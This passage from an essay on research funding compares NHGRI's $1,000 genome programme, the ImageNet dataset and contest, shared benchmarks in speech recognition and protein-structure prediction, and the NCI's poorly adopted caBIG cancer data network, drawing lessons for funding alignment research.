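| October 2015 | $1,245 | $744,243 |
| May 2022 | $525 | $78,229 |

A cost that starts at *C*₀ and halves every two years is *C*₀ × 2^(−*t*/2) after *t* years. Under Moore's law, the price would have halved about ten times in the roughly 20.7 years from September 2001 to May 2022, to somewhere near $75,000. The actual price was about 150 times lower than the figure in the table. It fell by a factor of about 181,000, which is 17.5 halvings, or one every 14 months.

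The average covers three periods in which the price fell at very different rates. From 2001 to October 2007, under Sanger sequencing, it halved about every 20 months, slightly faster than Moore's law. From then until January 2012, as the centres switched to parallel machines, it halved about every five months. Since 2012 it has halved only about every 32 months, slower than Moore's law.

The estimates include labour, chemicals, overheads, initial data processing, submission to a public database, and a share of the price of the machines. They leave out quality control, the development of new technology, and everything after the raw data, such as finding the variants in a person's genome and working out what they mean. For most of the period they are also theoretical. Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain that the centres were often sequencing other species, including chickens and honeybees, and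 that NHGRI multiplied their cost per base by the size of a human genome.

NHGRI also changed how much sequence it counted as one genome, from sixfold coverage with Sanger machines to thirtyfold with most parallel machines, which produce shorter reads. The cost of a raw base therefore fell about five times as much as the cost of a genome, or nearly 900,000-fold by 2022. Switzerland Omics' *When sequencing became infrastructure* (2026) gives a fall of more than a million-fold, which is roughly right for a raw base. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand reject dividing the project's $2.7 billion by $525, which gives a fall of about five-million-fold, because the larger figure includes much besides one human genome.

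NHGRI's estimates stop in 2022, and more recent prices are less reliable. *Sequencing Costs*, an online guide for researchers, gives a price of about $3 per billion bases on most leading machines in August 2025. Thirtyfold coverage of a human genome takes 90 billion bases, which would cost about $270, plus sample preparation. Complete Genomics' *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* (2024) puts the price of a genome below $100, but the company sells sequencing machines, and its figure may not include the same costs as NHGRI's.

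### Ten years of grants for rival methods

The $1,000 target started as a joke. Jeffery Schloss, who ran the programme, told the journalist Meredith Salisbury in 2014 that someone had suggested the figure at a planning meeting and that it was "completely ludicrous" at the time. It still went into NHGRI's strategic plan. When the first grants went out in 2004, a good draft of a mammal's genome took 100 machines three or four months and cost about $10 million, according to NHGRI's *The Road to the $1000 Genome* (2010). The programme aimed to cut the cost a hundredfold in five years and another hundredfold over the next five.

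NHGRI's centres reached the first target, $100,000 per genome, in 2009, almost exactly on time. Illumina, the company that makes most of the world's sequencing machines, claimed to have reached the $1,000 genome in January 2014. By NHGRI's broader accounting, the centres' cost did not fall below $1,000 until February 2019.

The programme spent at most about $20 million a year on ordinary grants, and its ten-year total was slightly more than the $199 million that NHGRI gave its sequencing centres in 2002 alone. It funded methods that might work soon, such as miniaturized Sanger sequencing, as well as some that might never work, such as nanopore sequencing. Grantees working on nanopores tried to pull a DNA molecule through a hole about two billionths of a metre wide and identify the bases from changes in an electric current. In 2008, NHGRI gave a Harvard group $6.5 million for nanopore research,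 and its 2010 awards included an attempt to label bases with heavy atoms and read them under an electron microscope.

NHGRI had to change how NIH judged proposals before it could fund work like this. In *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond*, Schloss writes that reviewers around 1990 tended to see developing technology as a side activity for laboratories, and producing large datasets as inferior to testing a hypothesis. NIH therefore set up a separate panel for genome proposals. It also looked for applicants outside biology, and 35 of the 67 people who won grants from the $1,000 Genome programme between 2004 and 2013 had never had an NIH research grant before.

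Outsiders might easily have spent years on a clever device that no biologist wanted, so programme staff encouraged them to find a biologist who would explain what experiments the device would make possible. As a condition of funding, companies and academics also had to present their progress to one another at annual meetings. Schloss thought each group probably knew the answers to some of the others' questions.

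### Who deserves the credit

Eric Green, NHGRI's director, called this the most successful technology programme in the history of NIH (NHGRI, 2016). Schloss says it contributed to versions of nearly every new sequencing technology on the market. Both men have an interest in the programme being seen as a success, and "contributed" may only mean that it helped a laboratory test a machine someone else had invented.

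The winning method began outside the programme. Two Cambridge chemists, Shankar Balasubramanian and David Klenerman, founded Solexa in 1998, while the Human Genome Project was still running. Solexa developed the coloured, removable blocks described above, and Illumina bought the company and made its method the standard. *The future of sequencing* (Greenleaf and Sidow, 2014) reports that Schloss, at a 2014 conference, recounted how the programme had helped to drive other systems, including 454, SOLiD, Helicos and Ion Torrent. By 2017 the first three were no longer in development.

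The company 454 has a better claim than Solexa to be a product of the programme, because it won two grants in the first round (Bio-IT World, *NIH Announces Last Round of Advanced DNA Sequencing Grants*, 2014). But that round was in October 2004 and 454 was selling a machine in 2005, so it must have done most of the essential work before the money arrived. When NHGRI later announced $32 million in new grants, Powledge wondered in *Genomes galore* whether recent papers on two new methods had prompted the announcement.

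The programme deserves more credit for the methods that read long stretches of a single molecule. Pacific Biosciences grew out of research at Cornell and received several of the programme's grants. David Deamer and Daniel Branton had the idea of nanopore sequencing in 1989 and first got NHGRI money for it in 1995. The first commercial nanopore machine came twenty years later, a wait few investors would have accepted. It was made by Oxford Nanopore, which had no direct NHGRI funding but licensed the work of many NHGRI grantees. Long-read machines can detect large rearrangements of the genome that short reads miss, though they did not cause the great fall in price.

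Private companies spent more than the programme did. Schloss estimated that each system on the market had cost $150 million to $200 million to commercialize. Six such systems would have cost roughly $1 billion, four to five times the total of all the grants. A source interviewed by Genome Biology (2004) had already questioned whether companies needed more incentive, though she thought public money could still act as a catalyst.

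NHGRI may have contributed more as a customer. It gave its sequencing centres about $1.3 billion from 2004 to 2014, based on yearly budgets listed by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, and the centres spent part of this on new machines. Schloss says that companies often released machines too early and that skilled users had to find the faults. These companies needed buyers who could work with unreliable machines, and NHGRI funded several. By Schloss's account, costs fell about three years after the first commercial machines appeared.

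Competition probably helped too. Shendure and colleagues observe that the rivalry among companies faded after 2012, around the time prices stopped falling so quickly. If rivalry pushed Illumina to cut its prices, grants to companies that eventually lost were not wasted. But the price decline may instead have slowed because the easiest improvements had run out.

A rough calculation suggests that the programme would have paid for itself even if it caused only a small part of the fall in costs. NHGRI gave its centres about $110 million in both 2009 and 2010, but they produced more than four times as much sequence in the second year. At 2009 prices, the 2010 output would have cost nearly $480 million. If the grants brought the fall in costs forward by a year, the extra sequence from NHGRI's own centres was worth more than the whole programme cost. This overstates the benefit to the centres, since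 nobody would have bought that much sequence at the old price, but it also leaves out the benefit to every other laboratory. Nobody knows whether the grants did save a year, because we can't observe what Solexa and its rivals would have done without them.

### What cheap sequencing was good for

As sequencing became cheaper, biologists could do studies that had been too expensive. In 2002 the HapMap consortium wanted to study common genetic differences between people using samples from more than 250 genomes. Sequencing them all might have cost $2.5 billion, so the researchers examined selected regions instead. By 2008 a genome cost a few hundred thousand dollars, and the 1000 Genomes Project could sequence far more people, though at low coverage. In 2010 researchers showed that they could find the gene behind a rare inherited disease by sequencing only the protein-coding parts of a few patients'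 genomes.

From 2003, NHGRI also used its grants to pay for general sequencing capacity at its centres and let outside scientists propose what to sequence. It expected many of the best ideas to come from people who had interesting questions but no sequencing equipment. Astronomers get time on Hubble in a similar way. Later, smaller machines let individual laboratories do their own sequencing without the centres.

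Some of the most valuable uses of cheap sequencing, such as measuring gene activity, had little to do with reading new genomes. A cell makes RNA copies of the genes it is using. Biologists can convert that RNA back into DNA, sequence millions of fragments and count how many came from each gene to see how active it was. They now do this with single cells. A Sanger machine could do the same in principle, but sequencing enough fragments for large counts would have been far too expensive.

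The new machines also turned out to suit ancient DNA, which survives in short, damaged pieces mixed with a great deal of DNA from microbes. The machines read DNA in millions of short pieces anyway, so the fragmentation matters little, and researchers can pick out the human pieces by comparing them with the reference genome. Doctors also found a use for sequencing in pregnancy. A pregnant woman's blood contains enough fetal DNA to test for some genetic disorders without putting a needle into the womb, which Schloss called "really quite astounding".

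Most of the medical benefits that had justified the Human Genome Project did not begin to appear until years later, according to Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, who both worked on NHGRI's sequencing programmes. Sequencing helped soonest with diseases in which one change in the DNA has a large effect, such as rare inherited diseases and some cancers. Researchers have found nearly 300 genes that help drive cancer, and doctors increasingly sequence tumours to choose a drug.

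Common conditions such as heart disease and schizophrenia proved much harder. Studies have linked more than 70,000 genetic variants to human traits and diseases, but dozens or hundreds of genes may contribute to a single disease, and most variants have a weak effect. Most also lie outside the parts of the genome that code for proteins, where it is hard to tell which gene they influence. With more data, researchers can find more of these variants, but they still have to work out what the variants do. Switzerland Omics now regards interpretation rather than sequencing as the main obstacle.

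### A familiar molecule in an unfamiliar genome

Sequencing already had a shared paradigm by 1990. Biologists agreed that DNA carries hereditary information and knew how cells copy it and translate it into proteins, so they knew the order of its bases was worth measuring. Funders could compare rival methods by their cost per base at a given accuracy, whereas early thermometer makers didn't agree on a scale.

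Researchers could easily check the accuracy of any company's new machine by using it to sequence DNA whose sequence was already known. Several inventors of parallel sequencing did this in 2005. One group tested its method on the bacterium *E. coli*, and Solexa used phiX174, a tiny virus that Sanger's group had sequenced in the 1970s.

Sequencing was not short of ideas either. According to *Cultivating DNA Sequencing Technology After the Human Genome Project* (Schloss, Gibbs and colleagues, 2020), the alternatives to Sanger's method in 2003 rested on older ideas that nobody had fully developed. The programme mainly paid for the engineering needed to find out which worked. In terms of the earlier toy calculation, each method had a reasonable chance of success, so a few dozen well-funded attempts were likely to produce at least one that worked.

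Genomics is a closer match. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand describe the early questions about genomes as "rather poorly formed", because biologists knew so little about genomes. They were not even sure how many genes people have. Most of the questions the first human sequence helped answer had not been among NIH's reasons for funding it. Yet many of the later questions were sharper versions of ones that population geneticists had been asking for decades with cruder data. Like astronomers, biologists therefore already had some of the theory they needed to use the new tool.

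A funder of alignment research could copy much of the programme's management, including the mix of safe and risky grants, the compulsory meetings and the requirement to find a user. The target of a ten-thousandfold cut in cost would be harder to copy, because the funder would first have to decide which measurement was worth making and find a test case for it, as the phiX174 genome was for sequencing.

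## ImageNet and the shared test in computer vision

An inventor could test a new sequencing machine on a virus genome that biologists had already read. Computer vision had no test as convincing in the mid-2000s. Its researchers write programs that recognise what is in a picture, and they tested these programs on small collections such as Caltech 101, which had about 9,000 images of 101 kinds of object. A program could do well on so few pictures by learning their quirks.

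ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her group began publishing in 2009. In 2012 a neural network won the contest based on it by a wide margin, and most of the other contestants switched to neural networks within a year. ImageNet looks like the best candidate for a dataset that caused a scientific revolution.

### Fourteen million labelled photographs

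When Li began planning ImageNet in 2006, most of her colleagues were trying to write better algorithms. She thought the programs had been trained on too few pictures. A program trained on five pictures of cats may memorize those five and fail to recognize the cat in a sixth, a problem known as overfitting.

Li took her categories from WordNet, a database in which linguists had arranged English nouns in a hierarchy, with "German shepherd" under "dog" and "dog" under "mammal". When Li arrived at Princeton in 2007, her neighbour in the computer science building was Christiane Fellbaum, who had spent twenty years on WordNet, according to Princeton Engineering's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*. WordNet has about 80,000 noun categories. Li's group hoped to find 500 to 1,000 good pictures for most of them, or about 50 million in all.

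Deng, Dong and colleagues wrote in *ImageNet* (2009) that they collected candidate pictures from image search engines. Each search returned a limited number of results, so they also searched for synonyms and translated the searches into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Many of the results were wrong, so somebody had to look at every picture. Li reported in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things* (2010) that an average of 26% of the candidates for mammals showed the right animal. The share ranged from 80% for bottlenose dolphins to 1% for the fanaloka, a small mammal from Madagascar.

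Li first planned to pay students $10 an hour to check pictures. She assumed 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate pictures each, three people checking every picture, and a speed of two pictures a second. That comes to 40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600 million seconds, or 19 years of nonstop work. The group then considered having existing software choose the pictures and people correct the results. It dropped the idea because a dataset made by machines can only match the best algorithms of its time, as Li and Deng put it in *Where have we been?* (2017). The answers would have depended on the programs they were supposed to test.

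In the summer of 2008 a graduate student told Li about Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people did short tasks for small payments. ImageNet grew from zero images in July 2008 to 3 million that December and 11 million by April 2010. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part.

The workers read a definition and clicked on the pictures that matched it. Some skipped the definition, which mattered for words like "keyboard" that can also mean a rack of hooks for keys, so the group added a quiz. Several people voted on each picture, and the number of votes needed depended on the category. By the group's estimate, a picture with two votes in favour and none against was 97% likely to show a cat, but only 83% likely to show a Burmese cat. The group therefore had at least ten people vote on a sample of pictures from each category, and used those votes to decide how much agreement to require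 for the rest. A separate set of people then checked 80 categories and found 99.7% of the pictures correct.

ImageNet had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories when Deng and colleagues described it in 2009. By August 2014 it had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. It was still far short of the 50 million images the group had hoped to reach within two years, but it was much larger than any carefully labelled collection before it.

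ImageNet was also cheap compared with the Human Genome Project. Li's estimate of 600 million seconds is about 167,000 hours, which would have cost $1.7 million at the students' wage. The finished dataset covered only about half the number of categories used in that estimate, so the labelling may well have cost less, though researchers' salaries and computers would add to the total.

Even so, Li struggled to raise money. She later said that she won none of the federal grants she applied for, and that reviewers wrote that it was shameful for Princeton to research such a topic and that the proposal's only strength was that she was a woman. Olga Russakovsky, who joined the project as a graduate student, told Princeton Engineering that "prestige comes from building models" and that most people wondered why collecting a dataset would be interesting. NIH's reviewers had looked down on large biological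 datasets in much the same way around 1990. The organisers of a leading conference gave the ImageNet paper a poster instead of a talk, and Li's team handed out branded pens to attract visitors.

### A thousand categories and five guesses

To get people to use the dataset, Li's group started a yearly contest in 2010, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. Its main task used a fixed set of 1,000 categories. From 2012 to 2014, every team got the same 1,281,167 labelled training images and another 50,000 for checking its progress. The organisers withheld the labels of 100,000 test images. Each team ran its program on those images and sent its answers to a server for scoring. The leading teams explained their methods at a workshop.

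The scoring had to allow for pictures that show more than one thing. The organisers could afford only one label per picture, so a photograph of a strawberry and an apple might have only the label "strawberry". A program that answered "apple" would seem wrong without having made a mistake. The solution, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues explained in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), was to allow five guesses. A program's top-5 error is the share of test images for which none of its five guesses matches the label:

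error = (1/*N*) Σᵢ minⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ

Here *N* is the number of test images, and *d*ᵢⱼ is 0 if guess *j* for image *i* is right and 1 if it is wrong. The smallest *d* for an image is therefore 0 if any guess is right. The organisers also tried counting only the first guess, and penalising a program less for confusing two breeds of dog than for confusing a dog with a ship. All the measures ranked the teams in the same order, so the organisers kept the simplest.

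| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC Labs with two universities | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (University of Toronto) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | 3.57% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, the 2015 figure from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the last two from the 2017 winners' slides on ImageNet's website.

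People often describe the 2015 result as better than human because its error rate was below the 5.1% that Andrej Karpathy scored when he practised on the categories and then labelled test images himself. According to Li and Deng, the human errors came partly from fine distinctions and from forgetting that a category existed. Since 120 of the 1,000 categories are breeds of dog, the 5.1% figure is a poor measure of how well people see. By 2017 there was hardly any error left to reduce, and the organisers ended the contest.

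### The 2012 result

The best programs of 2010 and 2011 worked in two stages. They first summarised each picture with features that researchers had designed by hand, such as the directions of the edges in each small patch. Most of the ingenuity went into designing these features. A fairly simple statistical method then learned which summaries went with which label.

AlexNet was a convolutional neural network that learned its own features. In such a network, small filters slide across the image and respond to the same pattern wherever it appears. The first layer of filters detects simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine them into more complex ones. During training, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much each of the network's 60 million numbers contributed to a wrong answer and adjusts that number slightly. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton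 trained AlexNet in five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

AlexNet's top-5 error was 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo. Some accounts give 15.3%, the score of a version trained on extra ImageNet pictures.

The older, hand-designed approach may already have been nearing its limits. No other team in 2012 matched the 25.8% error rate that Xerox had achieved the year before, and Xerox's new entry scored 27.1%. The comparison is slightly unfair because the organisers had replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, which are hard to tell apart.

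In 2013 the contest drew 24 teams, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks. Researchers who had spent years refining hand-made features had largely given them up after one result.

### How much the dataset caused

Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* argues that AlexNet would not have succeeded without ImageNet, which is probably right. AlexNet had about 47 adjustable numbers for each training image. The 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC, the leading contest before ImageNet, had roughly 22,000 images, so AlexNet would have had nearly 2,800 adjustable numbers per image if it had been trained on them. A network with that many can easily fit its training images without learning anything that works on new ones.

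ImageNet was probably only one cause of the deep learning boom. Convolutional networks dated from the 1980s, and banks had used them to read cheques. Graphics processors had become much easier to use for other calculations after 2007, when the chip company Nvidia released CUDA, a programming system. The Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* concludes that the networks, the data and the processors each needed the others. If so, dividing the credit among them makes little sense, and a funder should ask which one was missing and how soon somebody else would have supplied it.

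The boom in neural networks would probably have come without ImageNet, perhaps a few years later. Neural networks were already starting to beat other methods on other tasks. In 2011 a group at Microsoft used them to cut the error rate by about a third on a standard test of transcribing telephone conversations. The same year, a Swiss group's convolutional network, trained on graphics processors, won a contest in recognising German traffic signs. Neither result depended on ImageNet. The internet was also full of photographs, and other groups were building larger collections.

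ImageNet's more distinctive contribution was to settle an argument about whether neural networks worked for computer vision. During the 1990s and 2000s, researchers joked that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title made a leading machine learning conference less likely to accept it. Jitendra Malik, a prominent computer vision researcher and one of the sceptics, recalls telling Hinton that only results on the field's own real-world datasets would convince people. Good scores on handwritten digits did not count, because the field considered them a toy problem. When AlexNet won, sceptics still wondered whether the method would work on other tasks and whether other groups could reproduce it. Within a year or two, their own experiments had clearly shown that both were possible.

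The toy calculation in the first section treated a useful tool as one that makes trials cheaper or more likely to succeed. ImageNet raised the chance of success for networks that needed a lot of data, and it made a success hard to dismiss. It didn't make trials cheaper, since training on a million images took far more computing than training on a few thousand. Computer vision already had plenty of ideas in 2009. One of the best was about thirty years old, but the field lacked a test on which that idea could beat the alternatives.

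ImageNet's scores were believable because people had checked its pictures, which was the expensive part of building it. Size alone would not have made it a good test. The TinyImages collection had 80 million pictures in 2008, but they were only 32 pixels wide and no one had checked them by hand. Deng and colleagues estimated that 10% to 25% of the pictures in each category were correct, so when a program disagreed with a label, the label was more likely to be wrong than right.

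Li and Deng list the return of neural networks among ImageNet's unexpected outcomes. They had expected researchers to make much more use of the WordNet hierarchy, but few did. Most projects also used only about a million of the images. A funder who backed ImageNet for its hierarchy would have made a good investment for the wrong reason. Similarly, many of Hubble's best-known discoveries were unplanned.

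ImageNet also proved valuable well beyond the contest, in a way that surprised the organisers. Researchers found that they could take a network trained on ImageNet and train it a little further on another task, even with only a few thousand pictures, because the first training had already given it useful features. Other groups could therefore benefit from ImageNet even if they had no interest in its categories.

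### Speech recognition in the 1980s

Li and Krishna (2022), in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, credit much of computer vision's progress to researchers' pursuit of shared critical problems. A shared benchmark compares rival methods on a fixed task, with common data and a common score. The ImageNet contest followed the example of PASCAL VOC, which began in 2005, but shared benchmarks are older. Their best-known early use was in speech recognition programmes run by the US government.

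Speech recognition in the 1960s had a reputation much like the one Yudkowsky gives alignment research. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, complained in a published letter that people in the field behaved like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers. He thought they attracted money with impressive demonstrations and learned little from them. The Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, nevertheless funded a five-year programme from 1971. One of its systems could recognise about a thousand words, but people disagreed about how to judge the results, and the agency did not continue the programme.

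When DARPA returned to speech recognition in the mid-1980s, its programme manager Charles Wayne made shared testing a condition of funding. Every group got the same recordings to train on. The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, held back other recordings and used them to count the words each system got wrong. The linguist Mark Liberman says the method protected the funders from glamour and deceit, because a good demonstration no longer helped a group whose error rate was high. Many researchers disliked being tested this way at first, but they found that they could try an idea, get a score within hours and learn which of their rivals' tricks were worth copying.

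Shared testing thus let funders support work they did not fully understand and gave researchers much faster feedback. It also partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint that neither funders nor researchers can tell good alignment work from bad. Speech researchers did not need a theory of language to agree on whether a machine had transcribed the words correctly.

According to Liberman, error rates under this system typically fall by a fixed percentage each year towards a limit set by the task and the quality of the data. ImageNet's winning error fell by an average of 30% a year from 2010 to 2017, but much less steadily, with a 9% fall in 2011 and a 36% fall in 2012. Steady competition can improve an accepted method a little each year, but the large jump in 2012 came from people using a method that most of the field had rejected. A benchmark can give such people a fair chance, but it can't produce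 them.

### Fifty years of protein structures

The nearest equivalent in biology took far longer. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. By the early 1970s, the biochemist Christian Anfinsen had shown in experiments that the amino acid sequence can be enough to fix the shape. But calculating the shape from the sequence proved extremely hard, so biologists had to measure it instead, often by growing crystals of the protein and firing X-rays at them. This could take months or years for a single protein.

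In 1971 crystallographers set up the Protein Data Bank at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York to store these measurements. It began with seven structures. Depositing data was voluntary at first, and journals and funders began to insist on it only around 1990. By 2020 the archive held about 170,000 structures, free for anyone to use.

The data bank supplied the training examples, but its contents were public, so it could not by itself provide a fair test. Someone who claimed to have predicted a known structure might have adjusted the method until it gave the right answer. In 1994 John Moult and other researchers started CASP, a contest held every two years. Its organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose unpublished structures have just been measured or soon will be. Contestants receive only the sequences and submit predicted structures, which independent assessors compare with the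 measured ones.

The main score works as follows. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and find what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1 ångström of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom). They do the same for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms and take the average:

GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

A perfect prediction scores 100. The wide distances give some credit to a prediction that gets only the general shape right. This was important in the early contests, because if only near-perfect answers had earned credit, almost everyone would have scored zero and there would have been no reason to prefer one method to another.

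For much of the decade before 2018, the best teams scored only around 40 on the hardest proteins. That year DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, entered a neural network called AlphaFold, which scored close to 60. In 2020 a redesigned AlphaFold reached a median of 87 on the hardest proteins and 92 on all of them. Moult had suggested that a score of about 90 was comparable with experimental measurements. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

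AlphaFold came 49 years after the data bank opened and 26 years after the first CASP, while AlexNet came three years after the ImageNet paper. The time needed to produce each answer explains part of the difference. Almost anyone can say within a second whether a picture shows a dog, but determining one protein structure could take up much of a doctoral student's time. AlphaFold also depended on other tools that had to be developed first. It compares a protein with its relatives in other species, because amino acids that touch each other tend to change together during evolution, and it found those relatives in databases that cheap DNA sequencing had filled. It also used neural network methods that had spread after 2012.

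This makes the data bank hard to judge as an investment in prediction. After twenty years it had not solved the folding problem, but biologists had used its structures all along to design drugs and to understand how enzymes work. That use justified its budget even without AlphaFold. CASP was useful during the slow years because it kept showing that supposed solutions did not work, which at least makes a field less likely to reward the wrong people.

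Both contests depended on answers that people could get without using the programs being tested, by looking at a picture or measuring a crystal. Alignment researchers have such answers only for flaws they planted themselves.

### Errors in the labels and tuning to the score

Some of ImageNet's labels were wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images and found five wrong labels, or 0.3%. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and two colleagues estimated that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong. Their figure is higher partly because they also counted pictures that show two of the listed objects but have a label for only one. Allowing five guesses per image hides many of these errors. Errors of this size could not have changed the result in 2012, when almost ten percentage points separated the top two teams, but they make it much harder to interpret a drop in the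 error rate from 2.99% to 2.25%.

A more serious worry was that thousands of researchers had spent years choosing whatever worked on the same images. Each choice could fit the field's methods slightly more closely to those images without making the methods better at recognizing what was in others. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and three colleagues at Berkeley tested this by collecting 10,000 new images using the original procedure. Programs that had done well on the old images were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new ones, counting only their first guess.

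Despite the drop, the programs stayed in almost the same order, and those that had improved most on the old images had improved even more on the new ones. If researchers had merely tuned their programs to the old test, the latest programs should have lost the most. Recht's group concluded that its new pictures were slightly harder. Logan Engstrom and colleagues reported in 2020 that much of the drop came from a statistical bias in how the group had selected its pictures, and that correcting for it left a drop of about four points. The contest scores had therefore exaggerated how well the programs worked, but they had put the programs in the right order, which is the main purpose of a shared benchmark.

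In 2015 the organisers barred a team from the Chinese company Baidu for a year for using multiple accounts to get around the limit of two submissions a week. A team that can check hundreds of versions of its model against the hidden answers will find one that does well by luck. Recent AI benchmarks have had a worse problem, because their questions and answers can end up in the text that companies train their models on.

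A program can also score well, without cheating, for a reason nobody intended. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues in Germany tested ImageNet-trained networks on altered pictures, such as a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. People usually called it a cat, while the networks tended to call it an elephant. The networks had learned to rely heavily on texture, which works well on ordinary photographs, and the top-5 error did not reveal that reliance.

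The score was also hard to drop once companies relied on it. Alex Berg, one of the organisers, said his team tried to retire part of the contest in 2014, but that companies including Google and Facebook objected. They liked having a single number to compare themselves by.

ImageNet's worst labels were in categories that the contest did not use. WordNet has thousands of words for kinds of people, including insults and words such as "kleptomaniac" that describe nothing visible in a photograph. Li's group had turned many of these words into categories and asked workers to match photographs of strangers to them. In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen put a program trained on these categories online, and it sometimes labeled visitors who uploaded a photograph of themselves with a slur. ImageNet's team, which was already reviewing the categories, judged 1,593 of the 2,832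 to be offensive or potentially offensive and removed about 600,000 pictures. The voting system had worked well for categories such as Burmese cat, where workers could see the difference from other cats. But it created a label whenever enough workers agreed, and it had no reliable way to reject a category that could not be judged from a picture.

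## caBIG, the cancer data network that few researchers used

The toy calculation in the first section assumed that researchers would adopt a new tool once they had it. Computer vision researchers adopted ImageNet, partly because the contest gave them a reason to, but most of the intended users of the Cancer Biomedical Informatics Grid (caBIG) did not adopt it. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI), which, like NHGRI, is part of the National Institutes of Health, spent at least $350 million on caBIG from 2004 to 2010, over $100 million more than the $1,000 Genome programme cost in ten years.

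### One network for every cancer centre

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a certain gene is unusually active in tumours that come back after treatment. One hospital may keep its records of the tissue samples, gene measurements and patients in three databases, and another hospital may use different names and codes for all of them. To combine the two hospitals' data, the researcher must first work out which entries mean the same thing.

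NCI had been working on part of this problem since 1999, when it began a project on standards for sharing data about gene activity. By July 2003 its plans had grown, and its staff started visiting cancer centres to ask what they needed. They visited 49 of the 61 NCI-designated centres in about six months. The centres mostly asked for software to manage clinical data and people to run it. A three-year pilot followed, and in 2007 NCI expanded caBIG to full scale.

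caBIG included a set of common vocabularies, kept in a registry that any centre or software company could use, and caGRID, software to link the centres' computers. Each centre would keep its data on its own machines and connect them to the network as a "node", so that researchers elsewhere could query the data. The NCI Cancer Bulletin reported in 2007 that more than 40 centres had enrolled and were going to make their systems compatible. NCI also paid for tools, eventually more than 70, for jobs such as enrolling patients in trials, tracking tissue samples and analysing genetic data. The designers wanted the tools to fit together like Lego bricks. All the software was free and open source.

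Goldberg (2011), a journalist at *The Cancer Letter*, attributes the programme's scale to the ambitions of Andrew von Eschenbach, then NCI's director, who wanted to eliminate suffering and death from cancer by 2015. The planners also expected caBIG's users to become a self-sustaining community that would take over much of the work from NCI.

### The review of March 2011

Harold Varmus became NCI's director in July 2010 and began reviewing its largest programmes. That November, NCI's Board of Scientific Advisors appointed eight scientists, led by Andrea Califano of Columbia University, to examine caBIG. They reported four months later in the National Cancer Institute's *An Assessment of the Impact of the NCI Cancer Biomedical Informatics Grid* (2011).

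The reviewers spent a day questioning caBIG's managers and main contractors, then emailed almost 75 people at 60 institutions and interviewed 59 people from 46 institutions. They spoke to directors of cancer centres, managers of computing facilities, leading researchers and people in industry. The sample was not random, and it included companies that sold rival software. One reviewer, David Lipman, ran the national centre behind GEO, a free database that competed with a caBIG tool. But supporters and critics of caBIG made many of the same points, which surprised the reviewers, and some of the most damaging figures came from the programme itself.

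caBIG's regular budget had risen from about $15 million in 2004 to more than $47 million in 2010, and it received another $87 million to $100 million from the government's economic stimulus. Shortly before the review came out, officials had told Goldberg's newspaper that the total was $200 million. The reviewers found the budget information inconsistent and very hard to decipher, so even their figure of $350 million is only a minimum.

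The programme spent at least $60 million on management by outside contractors, chiefly Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC-Frederick, not counting the stimulus projects. By its own accounts, overhead was 25% to 30% of its spending, and its leaders accepted this as inevitable. The reviewers calculated that the same $60 million could have given every cancer centre $200,000 a year for five years to buy software.

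### What the usage figures measured

caBIG's managers had impressive figures of their own. In June 2010 a presentation by the National Cancer Institute (2010) listed more than 2,300 participants from over 700 institutions, more than 40 applications, more than 120 nodes and 1.19 million tissue samples. Kenneth Buetow, caBIG's chief architect, told Goldberg early in 2011 that 56 of the 65 NCI-designated centres used it, each in its own way.

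These figures are a poor measure of how much work anyone did with caBIG. A centre could become a node by connecting a computer, even if nobody ever queried it, and could count as a user after adopting a single tool. The reviewers warned that the programme's usual figures for its clinical and infrastructure tools might "significantly overstate actual usage".

They relied instead on a chart from the programme that covered 51 centres and distinguished tools in regular use from plans and trials. Only seven centres had infrastructure tools such as caGRID in regular use. Another 20 were installing them, two planned to, and 21 had no activity or plans. These figures add up to 50, not 51. The University of Chicago, which had helped to develop caGRID, reported not using it.

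The review puts the cost of caGRID at $9.8 million in its summary and at least $8.9 million in its detailed findings. Computing staff at the centres told the reviewers that they needed Java programming experts to run it, that it had no graphical interface, even for basic administration, and that its design kept changing. A complete rewrite was already planned, so a centre that installed the current version might soon have to start again.

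The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large project to catalogue the genetic changes in tumours, should have been an ideal user of caBIG. Its analysis centres had to make their software "caBIG compliant", but they could reach the lowest level, bronze, fairly easily by documenting a web interface. Few if any of the project's investigators shared data over caGRID, so the number of compliant tools would have been a misleading measure of the grid's success.

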